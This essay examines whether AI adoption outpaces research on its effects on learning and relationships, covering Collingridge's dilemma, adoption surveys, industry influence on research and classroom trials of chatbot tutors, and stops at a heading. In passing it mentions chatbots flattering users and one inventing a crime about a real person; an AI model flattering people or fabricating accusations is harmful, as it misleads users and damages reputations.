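# The pace of AI deployment and society's slower understanding of its effects on thinking, schooling and relationships

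## What does it mean to say that AI is outrunning our understanding of it?

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, artificial intelligence has gone from a specialist's tool to something people use for homework, office work, medical questions and companionship. Many researchers, teachers and policymakers argue that its use has spread faster than anyone can find out how it affects thinking, learning and relationships. For example, a fourteen-year-old might start writing essays with a chatbot in September. By the following summer, the company that runs it may have replaced the underlying model several times, while researchers who began studying its effect on her writing in September would still be collecting data.

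Deployment means making an AI system available to users, as distinct from building it. Adoption means people or institutions using it, and researchers can measure it by how many do so, how often and for what. If a school district buys a licence and nobody uses it, the system has been deployed but not adopted. The evidence gap is the time between a product's wide use and reliable knowledge of its effects. A cumulative effect builds up through repeated use, or across many users, and may not be visible in a single session. Having a chatbot write one essay probably does a pupil little harm. Having it write her essays for four years might keep her from learning to organise an argument, but nobody can tell whether it will by watching her produce one essay.

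### The argument in steps

Put as strictly as it will go, the argument runs like this:

1. AI products reach large populations unusually fast, and they change while people are using them.
2. Reliable knowledge of what these products do to their users takes longer than that to produce.
3. Some of the effects are cumulative and appear late.
4. By the time they appear, people and institutions have come to depend on the products, and their use is hard to reverse.

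Therefore societies commit themselves to AI before they can judge it.

The argument depends on all of its premises. Fast adoption and slow research alone mean only that many people are, for a time, using something nobody has properly studied, which is true of most new products and often does no harm. Late effects make this more worrying, because an early, reassuring study may be right about the first month of use and useless for predicting the fifth year. Difficulty of reversal makes a late discovery more serious, because if a country can't easily give up chatbots, the harm may continue after people learn of it.

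The claim that AI is outrunning our understanding of it doesn't imply that AI is harmful, since it would be just as true of a technology that turned out well. People who accept the claim often conclude that deployment should slow down or proceed in stages, with one age group or a few schools at a time. That conclusion also requires the premise that proceeding would do more harm than delaying.

A rough inequality shows what the further premise involves. Let *p* be the chance that some use of AI does serious and lasting harm, *H* the amount of that harm a society could avoid if it learned of the danger early, *q* the chance that waiting brings the danger to light, and *B* the benefit people forgo while they wait. Leaving aside harm that a delay merely postpones, waiting is worth it only if

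*p* × *q* × *H* > *B*.

The premise about reversal is a reason to think *H* is large, but none of the four premises gives a figure for *p* or *B*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. If so, we would learn very little during a total halt, so *q* would be close to zero and the case for halting would be much weaker. *q* would be higher in a staged release, where some people use the product and comparable people do not yet.

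The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson accepts that technology moves fast but argues, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that the law must not chase it. He thinks lawmakers forecast badly, and that their early rules lock in early designs and protect the large firms that can afford to comply. He cites the small network Bluesky, which stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages. He would rather leave new harms to the old general law of injury, contract and fraud, which courts apply case by case. His objection to acting early is serious, and proponents of slowing down need to answer it. But courts can compensate only harms that somebody can name and prove, so they are poorly suited to dealing with effects that nobody has yet detected.

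### Where the idea comes from

The worry is at least a century old. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the problem cultural lag. He distinguished a society's material culture (its houses, machines and raw materials) from its adaptive culture (the customs, beliefs and laws through which people adjust to material things). Ogburn argued that material conditions usually change first, and the old ways persist in circumstances they no longer fit. He tried to measure the delay in years. Americans had cleared their forests freely when timber was plentiful and people were few. He estimated that the country needed an extensive conservation movement by about 1875 and did not get one until after 1904.

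His main case was industrial accidents. He cited an estimate of around 25,000 fatal accidents in the United States in 1913. Under the older liability laws, injured workers generally had to sue their employers, and in Illinois only about half of those who received compensation got it within two years. Laws that gave injured workers almost automatic compensation came later than they should have.

To measure a lag, Ogburn had to fix the date at which society ought to have acted, and he admitted that this was difficult. Anyone who now calls understanding of AI "late" has to make the same judgement about when it was due. Ogburn thought society could in principle adapt before a material change, though this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. He expected lags to accumulate if invention kept accelerating.

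David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, people could still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, describes the two halves of this Collingridge dilemma as an information bind and a power bind in ICDS's *Playing the shell game with technology* (2025). The power bind sets in when people have invested in a technology and the companies that profit from it have money for lobbyists. Calo complains that Americans in particular remember the information bind but forget the power bind.

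Collingridge also described how a technology can create the need for itself. Energy planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the planners conclude that they were right. He called this the hedging circle. Something similar could happen with AI. Schools might bring in chatbots because employers will expect them, while employers bring them in because school-leavers arrive used to them. Each decision would look prudent to the people making it, though neither would rest on evidence that the chatbots help.

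According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several options open, to keep monitoring technologies after they were established, and to prefer those whose mistakes are cheap to correct. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. This is not quite the advice that Adam Thierer, a sceptic of technology regulation, draws from the dilemma. In a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he reads it as an implicit case for controlling new technologies pre-emptively, while they are young.

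AI is a mixed case by those tests. A large data centre has all four features, but a chatbot has hardly any, since its maker can alter it overnight and a school can block it in an afternoon. The arrangements people make around the chatbot become hard to change, such as the coursework a teacher has stopped setting or the junior post a firm has stopped filling. So the premise that use is hard to reverse may hold for only some parts of AI's spread, and it needs checking case by case. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) also sets out and questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time looks the weakest here. Collingridge pictured a technology that is easy to change when new and hard to change later, whereas a chatbot stays easy to change for as long as its maker keeps revising it, and each revision makes some of what researchers had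 learned out of date.

The most recent precursor is the pacing problem, the mismatch between fast technical change and slower law and oversight. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes stated it as a rule that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes mostly welcomed this mismatch, and Thierer remarks that he saw it as closer to a pacing benefit. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) takes the more common, gloomier view. In it, Marchant argues that the gap has widened because computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. One of his examples is an American air-quality statute in which Congress tied deadlines to a particular ozone standard without allowing for changes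 to it, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically.

Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, apply the pacing problem to AI and add that the systems keep changing after release and that their risks depend on how they are used. A chatbot may be fairly harmless when it answers customers' questions but less so when it gives mental health advice. Their leading example is ChatGPT, which spread through education, law and healthcare within months, before institutions had policies for it.

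### Three lags that people confuse

Currie and colleagues also report that Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns and that the European Union sped up its negotiations on AI legislation. Italian regulators therefore acted within months, when nobody had reliable knowledge of how the chatbot affected pupils or patients. The law moved faster than the science in this case. Talking about a single "gap" hides that difference, and there are at least three delays to distinguish.

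The lag of law is the time between recognizing a problem and adopting a binding rule that deals with it. Ogburn's accident victims suffered from this lag. An injury such as a crushed hand was visible the day it happened, but the remedy came late. Law need not be slow, however. Calo points out that the United States amended its Constitution to prohibit alcohol and again to undo the prohibition, and that it rapidly changed its laws during the Second World War so that women could take the jobs men had left.

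The lag in science, or the evidence gap, is the wait for studies good enough to rely on. Early findings can also be wrong and remain accepted. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the findings of one dominant authority on environmental lead entrenched a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Faster research would have helped little while a single expert dominated the field.

The lag of everyday judgement is the time people take to learn how to live with a new technology. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this lag using the example of social media. Facebook users discovered only gradually that they needed to keep messages meant for friends away from parents and prospective employers. The European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove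 links to outdated information about them, emerged after about twenty years of growing internet traffic. Laboratory research could not have replaced that experience, because users' sense of what they wanted to keep private was changing over that time.

The argument that AI is outrunning our understanding depends mainly on science and everyday judgement lagging behind it, while the literature on the pacing problem is mainly about law. Evidence that parliaments act slowly is therefore weak support for the claim that people are slow to understand AI's effects. A country could pass an AI law every year and still not know whether chatbots weaken its pupils' reasoning.

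### The objection that technology does not move by itself

Scholars of technology and law object more fundamentally that the picture of a race is wrong. The best known of them is Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science, technology and society. *Making Order* (Jasanoff, 2007) lists "law lag" among the stories that lawyers and their critics tell about law and science, and rejects the assumption that technology acts and law merely reacts. Law is involved from the start, because patents determine what an inventor can own and liability rules determine who pays when the invention injures someone. Law therefore shapes the conditions in which technology develops, as Jasanoff puts it in *Law, Science, and Technology*. She still holds this view. The abstract of her recent lectures, the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, describes law and science as jointly making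 the world that each is supposed to respond to, a position she calls co-production.

Ogburn is open to this charge. He argued that people adopted steam power for comfort, speed and wealth, and that there was no reason to think they did so to suit any existing social arrangement. A follower of Jasanoff would reply that getting wealth from steam already depended on rules about property, companies and labour.

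Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm make the same case about AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). Since at least 2017, they write, governments have published strategies to speed AI from research into commercial use. Britain offered tax breaks, and in 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes. Their most telling example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared. The original draft left out general-purpose AI, which includes ChatGPT, partly because large technology companies had lobbied against covering it. The omission was therefore at least partly a choice about whom to regulate, though commentators who later wrote that ChatGPT had broken the EU's plan treated it as a failure of foresight. Calo adds that people who sell AI profit when policymakers believe it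 is too fast and too complicated to regulate, which gives them a motive to encourage that belief.

The AI Act is a strong example for this objection. The spending figures are weaker evidence, since $140 million was little compared with what the companies were investing, and a government can encourage an industry without controlling it. But even if every step in AI's spread traced back to some decision about funding, liability, procurement or scope, that would not show that the people who made those decisions knew what the products would do. A ministry can plan for years to put chatbots into classrooms and still not know how they affect a twelve-year-old's writing. The objection therefore doesn't refute the premises that knowledge comes slowly and effects appear late. Jasanoff herself supports them, writing with her co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology that changes in social relationships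 with technology are unpredictable and emerge only through long experience.

The suggestion that societies can only adjust to the pace of AI deployment has to be dropped. If ministries, school boards and investors help to set that pace, they can change it, and they are also partly responsible for how hard it is to reverse course. The word "commit" in the conclusion then becomes more accurate, because identifiable people are making the commitments. It also becomes fair to ask why those people did not pay for the research.

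Thierer takes the middle position that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. He expects people to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before. This is a reasonable description of much of the past. But muddling through works when people notice mistakes in time to correct them, so the disagreement is largely about the premise of late, cumulative effects. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the victim complains and the company finds out. If chatbots made a generation of pupils write somewhat worse, there would be no such complaint, because neither the pupils nor their teachers could see the essays the pupils would have written without chatbots.

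## How fast is AI reaching people, and is that faster than earlier technologies?

The argument's first premise is that AI products reach large populations unusually fast and keep changing once people are using them. The second claim is easier to check. On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (about half a school term), as the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on 12 October and within a month added Muse Ember, a low-cost model that Artificial Analysis had tested by 9 November.

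A new model doesn't always change what people use. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, for example, but only to selected users. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were available more widely but rarely used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reported in September 2025 that almost a year after these models were introduced, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They reported that use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically. Most of the new users began using thinking models because OpenAI had changed the product they already had.

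### How many people use it, and how often

The best running count comes from three economists who have surveyed American adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter since 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). The share using generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That is a gain of about 2.5 percentage points a quarter, and the latest quarter's gain, 3.9 points, was as large as any before it. But the economists ask only whether people use generative AI, for their job or otherwise, so someone who uses it twice a year can count as a user.

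Their survey is also the source of a much-repeated statistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field by the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts generative AI at close to 53% "population-level adoption" within three years, but the population is working-age Americans. Stanford HAI pooled the survey's quarterly results by year, and the four readings for 2025 average 52.6%. The same chapter gives the United States only 28.3% on a measure from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which ranks the country 24th in the world. Both estimates cover the same country and year, and much of the nearly twofold difference between them comes from how they define a user. Neither figure covers the whole world, where OpenAI's logs suggest that ChatGPT had reached about 10% of adults by mid-2025.

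Young people are much more likely than the general population to use generative AI tools. In the European Union, 63.8% of people aged 16 to 24 used these tools in 2025, compared with 32.7% of those aged 16 to 74, according to the Eurostat figures that Watanabe (2026) cites in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*. The European statistics start at age 16 and the American survey at 18, so neither covers children under 16.

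Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, may have the steepest recorded rise in AI use. Contractor and Reyes (2026, *Generative AI in Higher Education*) surveyed its students between December 2024 and February 2025 and found that 82.5% used AI for academic work, up from fewer than 10% before spring 2023. Only about a quarter of students responded, and keen AI users might have been more likely to answer, but a separate survey by the student newspaper reached more students and found 85.2%. In spring 2024, 87.5% of Harvard undergraduates reported using AI. Middlebury's figures are a poor guide to the whole country, but they show how quickly AI use can spread among young people who all have laptops and coursework deadlines.

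Only 10.6% of Middlebury students used AI daily or almost daily, which is fewer than 300 people in a college of 2,760. Another 22.2% used it a few times a month, and 23.5% a few times a semester.

Generative AI has gained a great many adult users in the United States since 2024, but there is not much sign that the typical user relies on it more heavily. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of American users now use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of working-age adults use it, daily users make up roughly 15% of that age group. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives the first estimates published by Bick and his co-authors, for August 2024, when 39.4% used it at all and 10.6% had used it every day of the previous week. Daily users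 therefore made up about a quarter of all users then too. (Their current series puts total use in that period about five points higher.) Ipsos polling offers some evidence of heavier use, with the share of people who said they used AI tools "often" rising from 17% to 24% after November 2025.

Any cumulative effect would presumably reach the daily users first, and they are a minority even where nearly everyone has tried the thing.

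### Faster than the PC or the internet?

Stanford HAI's comparison counts from each technology's first mass-market product. For computers that is 1981, when IBM released its PC. For the internet it is 1995, when the US government retired its research network, NSFNet, and commercial traffic could flow freely. For generative AI it is 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Measured this way, AI has spread much faster than the other two. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, write that the internet took around five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. They also write that personal computers took 20 years after 1981 to reach most American homes, and that electricity reached farms over 30 years after it reached cities. They work for Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude, but their comparison with the PC and internet draws on research by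 Bick and his co-authors.

The size of that lead depends on the start date. OpenAI let developers use GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, in 2020. Counting from then, AI's two years become four, barely faster than the internet's five. This test seems to me too harsh, because hardly any ordinary people could use GPT-3 in 2020.

 Universities and some offices were also online well before 1995, so an earlier start for the internet would make AI look faster still.

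Comparisons of adoption speed depend as much on what is counted as on the date. Buying a PC in the 1980s was a far bigger commitment for a family than typing a question into a free website is for a person today, so comparing homes that own computers with adults who use AI makes AI adoption look faster. Stanford HAI has American survey data on internet use only from 2001. For earlier years it relies on an International Telecommunication Union series that covers people of all ages, whereas its AI figure leaves out everyone over 64. Older people were slow to go online, so including them lowers the early internet figures.

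Watanabe, who works at the company Glasp, compared inequality in AI and internet use without relying on launch dates. He took each European country's rate of generative AI use in 2025 and looked for a year when the share of its people using the internet was within five percentage points of that rate. He found a match for 16 of 35 countries. In the typical matched country, the gap in use between people with high and low levels of education was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. In Austria, for example, 39.4% of people used AI in 2025 and 41.0% used the internet in 2003. Among Austrians with little formal education, 28.0% used AI in 2025 and 22.3% used the internet in 2003. Among the highly educated, 54.1% used AI and 78.9% used the internet in those years.

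School pupils may account for some of this narrowing. Eurostat classifies people by the education they have completed, so a seventeen-year-old still at school counts as low-education. In Czechia, 47.2% of the low-education group used AI, against 35.4% of the whole population. Watanabe thinks young people may be the reason but did not test this. One of his two measures of the gap also stopped being statistically significant when he dropped the five countries matched at their first year of internet data.

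He did not measure speed, but his matched years allow a rough check. Internet use in these countries reached the 2025 level of AI use between 2003 and 2010, eight to fifteen years after 1995, whereas AI took three years. The method leaves out Germany, France and Sweden, among others, because their internet use was already above that level when the statistics began. The true European contrast is therefore smaller, but only a very large correction would remove it.

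AI had a great advantage over earlier technologies because the phones, laptops and networks it needed were already in place. Contractor and Reyes say it spread quickly at Middlebury partly because students could use it free on devices they owned, and because it did in one place what they had previously pieced together from homework sites, grammar checkers and video tutorials. It might be fairer to compare AI with other apps. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook, Spotify and Netflix. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, which apparently took another year to get from 100 million to 200 million users.

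Early sign-ups therefore don't prove that AI is uniquely compelling, but this does little to weaken the premise that AI is spreading faster than society can understand its effects. A researcher who needs three years to measure an effect on reading has the same problem whether people adopted the product because it was very good or because it was free and already on their phones.

### The "normal technology" view

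Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that counting users measures the wrong thing. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, each of which can only move so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies and societies as electricity did, but "on the timescale of decades", because users must first learn what a tool is good for, and then organisations and laws must change around it. Those changes often require many parties to act together. Their example of this coordination failing is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

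*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that the share of American workers using AI in their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, though at least one other survey has found a recent fall. But fewer than 3% of tasks were regularly done with AI's help by a majority of the workers who do them, according to the workers' own reports. TechInformed, citing economists at the same bank, reports that AI use took up 5.2% of all American work hours in early 2026, or about two hours of a forty-hour week averaged over users and non-users.

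Job rules seem to affect AI use at least as much as what the software can do. Based on their tasks, 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would be expected to use AI, but 16.8% do. The researchers point to sensitive records as a reason. Among special education teachers, 70.9% use it, about twice the predicted rate, perhaps because they have more say over how they plan and prepare. Companies are more cautious than their staff. According to Stanford HAI, the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, was in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function in 2025. Executives surveyed in seven countries in mid-2026 expected only a net 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years.

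Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their view as the models have improved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, maintain that the pace of social transformation is limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, allows one exception, a break with the past such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) and calls the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal", with a few enthusiasts showing what a tool can do, others trying it, and people keeping it if it proves useful and abandoning it if it doesn't.

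Vinsel's test has the same problem as Thierer's idea of muddling through. A student can tell in one evening whether a chatbot saves her time, but not whether she is learning less, so a chatbot that reduced her learning would still pass.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the spread of AI companions, and the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, took most observers by surprise, and that nobody can say what AI's social effects will look like in three to five years. They also accept that something about AI's arrival is new. Each new capability becomes available to everyone at once, and each person has to decide straight away whether to use it, whereas people who went online in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell and they tried the internet at work or at a friend's house.

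### Private use runs ahead of institutions

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 33.7% of American adults surveyed had used generative AI outside work, while 26.4% of those with jobs had used it at work. It also cites an OpenAI report that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT are unrelated to work. The study itself tracked web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Judging by the sites people visited just before and after ChatGPT, they mostly used it for things like education, job hunting and looking up information. The data exclude phones, so they may miss much casual conversation.

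Even private use has spread unevenly. Younger and richer households took up ChatGPT faster, and Blank and colleagues found that the gap widened through 2024. This seems to conflict with the narrower education gap in Europe, but the two studies measure different divides, and only Watanabe compares AI with an earlier technology.

AI use has spread fast where it is private, free or nearly free, and up to the individual. It has spread much more slowly where it requires an employer's approval, access to confidential records or the reorganisation of a profession. Asking a chatbot to draft an essay, settle an argument or listen to one's troubles is the kind of use that has spread fast. A teenager doesn't need approval from a hospital lawyer or purchasing committee to use a free chatbot, and Narayanan and Kapoor's long timescale depends largely on such requirements slowing adoption.

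Slow institutions may make matters worse in education. If pupils change how they do homework within a year and schools take ten years to change what they set, pupils will spend most of that decade on assignments designed for people without chatbots. In one small example, Middlebury College had provided premium AI tools for its students, but only one in ten knew the tools existed, while more than eight in ten were using AI for their studies.

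## Why does understanding take longer than a product cycle?

Schools could revise their assignments sooner if they knew how chatbots affect learning. The argument's second premise is that researchers take longer to produce this knowledge than companies take to develop new products. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since nobody can measure the effect of a year's use in less than a year. But Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, who both study the effects of digital technology, think much of the delay comes from how societies organise and pay for research.

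Orben and Matias (2025) begin *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* with the death of Molly Russell, who was 14. A London coroner's inquest found that she had died by suicide in 2017 from depression and the negative effects of online content. More than seven years after her death, they write, scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies harm people.

### A cycle that keeps evidence late

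The University of Cambridge's summary of the paper describes what the researchers call a negative feedback cycle. Technology companies release products quickly, look for problems afterwards, and spend too little on researching their safety. That work then falls to scientists at universities and charities, who have a fraction of the companies' resources and often can't get the data they need. Good evidence that a product caused a harm, rather than merely coinciding with it, therefore comes late. Without it, governments find it harder to regulate. Companies that face little regulation have little reason to pay for safety research, so the next product reaches the public just as untested.

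A company that sells a homework chatbot could tell a parliament that nobody has proved the chatbot harms learning. That would be true, because nobody outside the company had the money or the records to check. Matias says some technology executives have allegedly refused to put substantial resources into safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

Public funding for research on a new technology comes late. Orben writes in Nature that funders have approved grants only once concern about a technology has reached a critical threshold. By then politicians want answers quickly, but showing that a technology harmed people requires following the same people for years. This part of the delay would remain even if every company shared its data freely.

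The step from late evidence to weak regulation is the least reliable in the cycle, because governments don't always wait for science, as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT showed. Governments may wait more often when the suspected harm is psychological, because companies can dispute its cause for longer.

### Who holds the data and the money

Most of the evidence for the cycle comes from social media, which researchers have studied for longer than chatbots. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares these researchers to climate scientists in a world where only oil and gas companies had the climate data. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook's owner Meta, waited almost two years for their data. After they produced several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with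 identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta did this on purpose. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

Companies can also influence a result through the design of a study. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors describe a large collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 American election. During the study period, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution. In one of the experiments, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The researchers treated this as not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested, which raised the probability of such a result by chance from 1.5% to 7.6%. That correction is sound practice,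 but in its own research on the platform's benefits to well-being, Meta had accepted any probability under 10%, and the effect on votes would have been significant by that standard.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for such ties between researchers and companies. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A reader could have found such a tie in only 20% of the articles. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

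A tie doesn't prove bias, and the definition is broad enough to include a paper about Twitter if one of its authors had a Google grant a few years earlier. The stronger evidence is that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, although academics who need a company's cooperation may also just study what its data allow them to. Research on mental health, which matters more here, had about the average share of papers with ties.

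The diagnosis fits AI less well, because companies' control of data hinders studies of everyday use much more than classroom experiments. OpenAI sells access to its models at prices a university can afford, so outside researchers can build a chatbot on one, give it to students and keep every message. But they still can't see what a pupil types into ChatGPT at home, or whether she types more each term.

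Companies also publish some unwelcome findings. Although Microsoft sells AI products, its *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reports that overdependence on chatbots can impair memory formation, and that tools such as ChatGPT can damage critical thinking when students use them without guidance. This suggests that companies don't simply conceal bad news. But the report reviews existing studies, and a company can publish such a review more easily than damaging figures about its own customers.

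More money and data wouldn't help much if researchers used them badly. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, blame recurring weaknesses in research methods for the misunderstanding of social media's harms. They want researchers to fix these weaknesses before a large number of new studies on AI and children repeat them. They also advise a measured, incremental approach, which is hard to combine with Orben and Matias's call for speed. Producing weak studies faster would give policymakers more to argue about without adding much reliable evidence.

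### One trial, from classroom to journal

A trial in a Turkish high school shows how long good research takes even when nobody obstructs it. When the trial began, there was "remarkably little causal evidence on AI's effects in education", Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, who reported the trial in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, built two maths tutors on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer.

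Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about fifty classes. The researchers randomly assigned each class to GPT Base, GPT Tutor or no AI, and ran four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's maths. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without laptops or books. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems, and both counted towards students' grades.

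During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 32 marks out of 100. GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17% (about 5 marks, or 0.2 standard deviations), while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as those without AI.

The researchers considered two explanations for the lower exam marks. The first was that GPT-4 might have taught students wrong methods, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But GPT-4's reasoning errors on a practice problem did not measurably lower students' marks on the matching exam problem. The second was that students used the chatbot as what the researchers call a crutch. Most seem to have copied its answers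 without working through them, because they were no better at catching its slips in arithmetic, which they knew well, than its errors of reasoning.

The dates of the trial and of OpenAI's releases run as follows.

| Date | The trial | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
| Autumn 2023 | Sessions in the school | GPT-4 Turbo |
| May 2024 | | GPT-4o |
| July 2024 | Preprint | |
| September 2024 | | o1-preview, the first "thinking" model |
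| July 2025 | Publication in PNAS | |
| August 2025 | | GPT-5 |

GPT-4 had been on sale for 16 months when Bastani and colleagues posted their preprint, and for well over two years when the journal published it. The preprint date matters more to the argument because The Hechinger Report, an education news site, covered the findings before peer review, so an attentive teacher could have known of them within a year of the fieldwork. The claim did become somewhat more cautious in the extra year. The preprint's title stated that generative AI can harm learning, whereas the published paper, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), limits the claim to chatbots without safeguards.

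This study was quick by the standards of education research because students took the exam straight after practicing, so it can't show what four years of homework with a chatbot would do. If the researchers had followed their ninth-graders to the end of high school, they would still be waiting for the results in 2027.

One trial is also seldom enough. In the same autumn, fewer than 200 Harvard students in an introductory physics course used an AI tutor in another experiment. KQED reported that they learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in their usual class, and in less time. A school board that read both results in 2024 could have concluded that AI tutoring was harmful or excellent, depending on which it believed. It would have needed more trials to learn how much of the difference came from the tutors, the students or the lessons the tutors replaced.

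### Can a finding outlast the model?

The trial may still be relevant even though GPT-4 is out of date, because it was about students, and students learn much as they did in 2023. Someone who copies an answer gets no practice at finding it, whether it came from GPT-4, a newer model or the back of the textbook. Better models could make copying more tempting. Half of GPT-4's answers were wrong, which gave a careful student some reason to check them, but a current chatbot would get nearly all of those problems right.

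*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) pooled 132 results from 36 university studies, with 7,229 participants. Students with AI did better than students without it by about half a standard deviation on average. The benefit was 0.46 standard deviations with GPT-3.5 and 0.33 with the more capable GPT-4, a difference that chance could easily explain. The teaching method did seem to matter, as AI helped most where students worked together, with a benefit of about one standard deviation.

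This is weaker support than it looks. Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that there is none. Both models were on sale by March 2023, so the comparison doesn't cover models that reason at length or carry out whole assignments. The finding about teaching methods is also shaky, because Fan and colleagues tested seven possible influences. If none of them mattered, there would still be roughly a 30% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Only 11 of the 132 results came from collaborative teaching.

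A later experiment at Middlebury College is a better test because it used a newer model and different students. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and about three quarters of that gain remained a week later.

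On average, AI helped at Middlebury, whereas GPT Base did harm in Turkey. But the Middlebury results partly support the explanation for that harm. Contractor and Reyes sorted the AI users by their conversations. About half mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things, and their test gains lasted. About a third had it do the work for them. They wrote better essays with AI, but the improvement didn't last once they had to write alone. In Turkey, the great majority had simply asked for answers. However, the Middlebury students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners anyway.

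The finding that seems to last is that students learn less when the chatbot does their thinking. How many students use it that way depends on the product, the task and the school. An education ministry that wants to know whether this year's chatbots are harming its pupils therefore needs recent data on how pupils use them.

### Why trials get harder as use spreads

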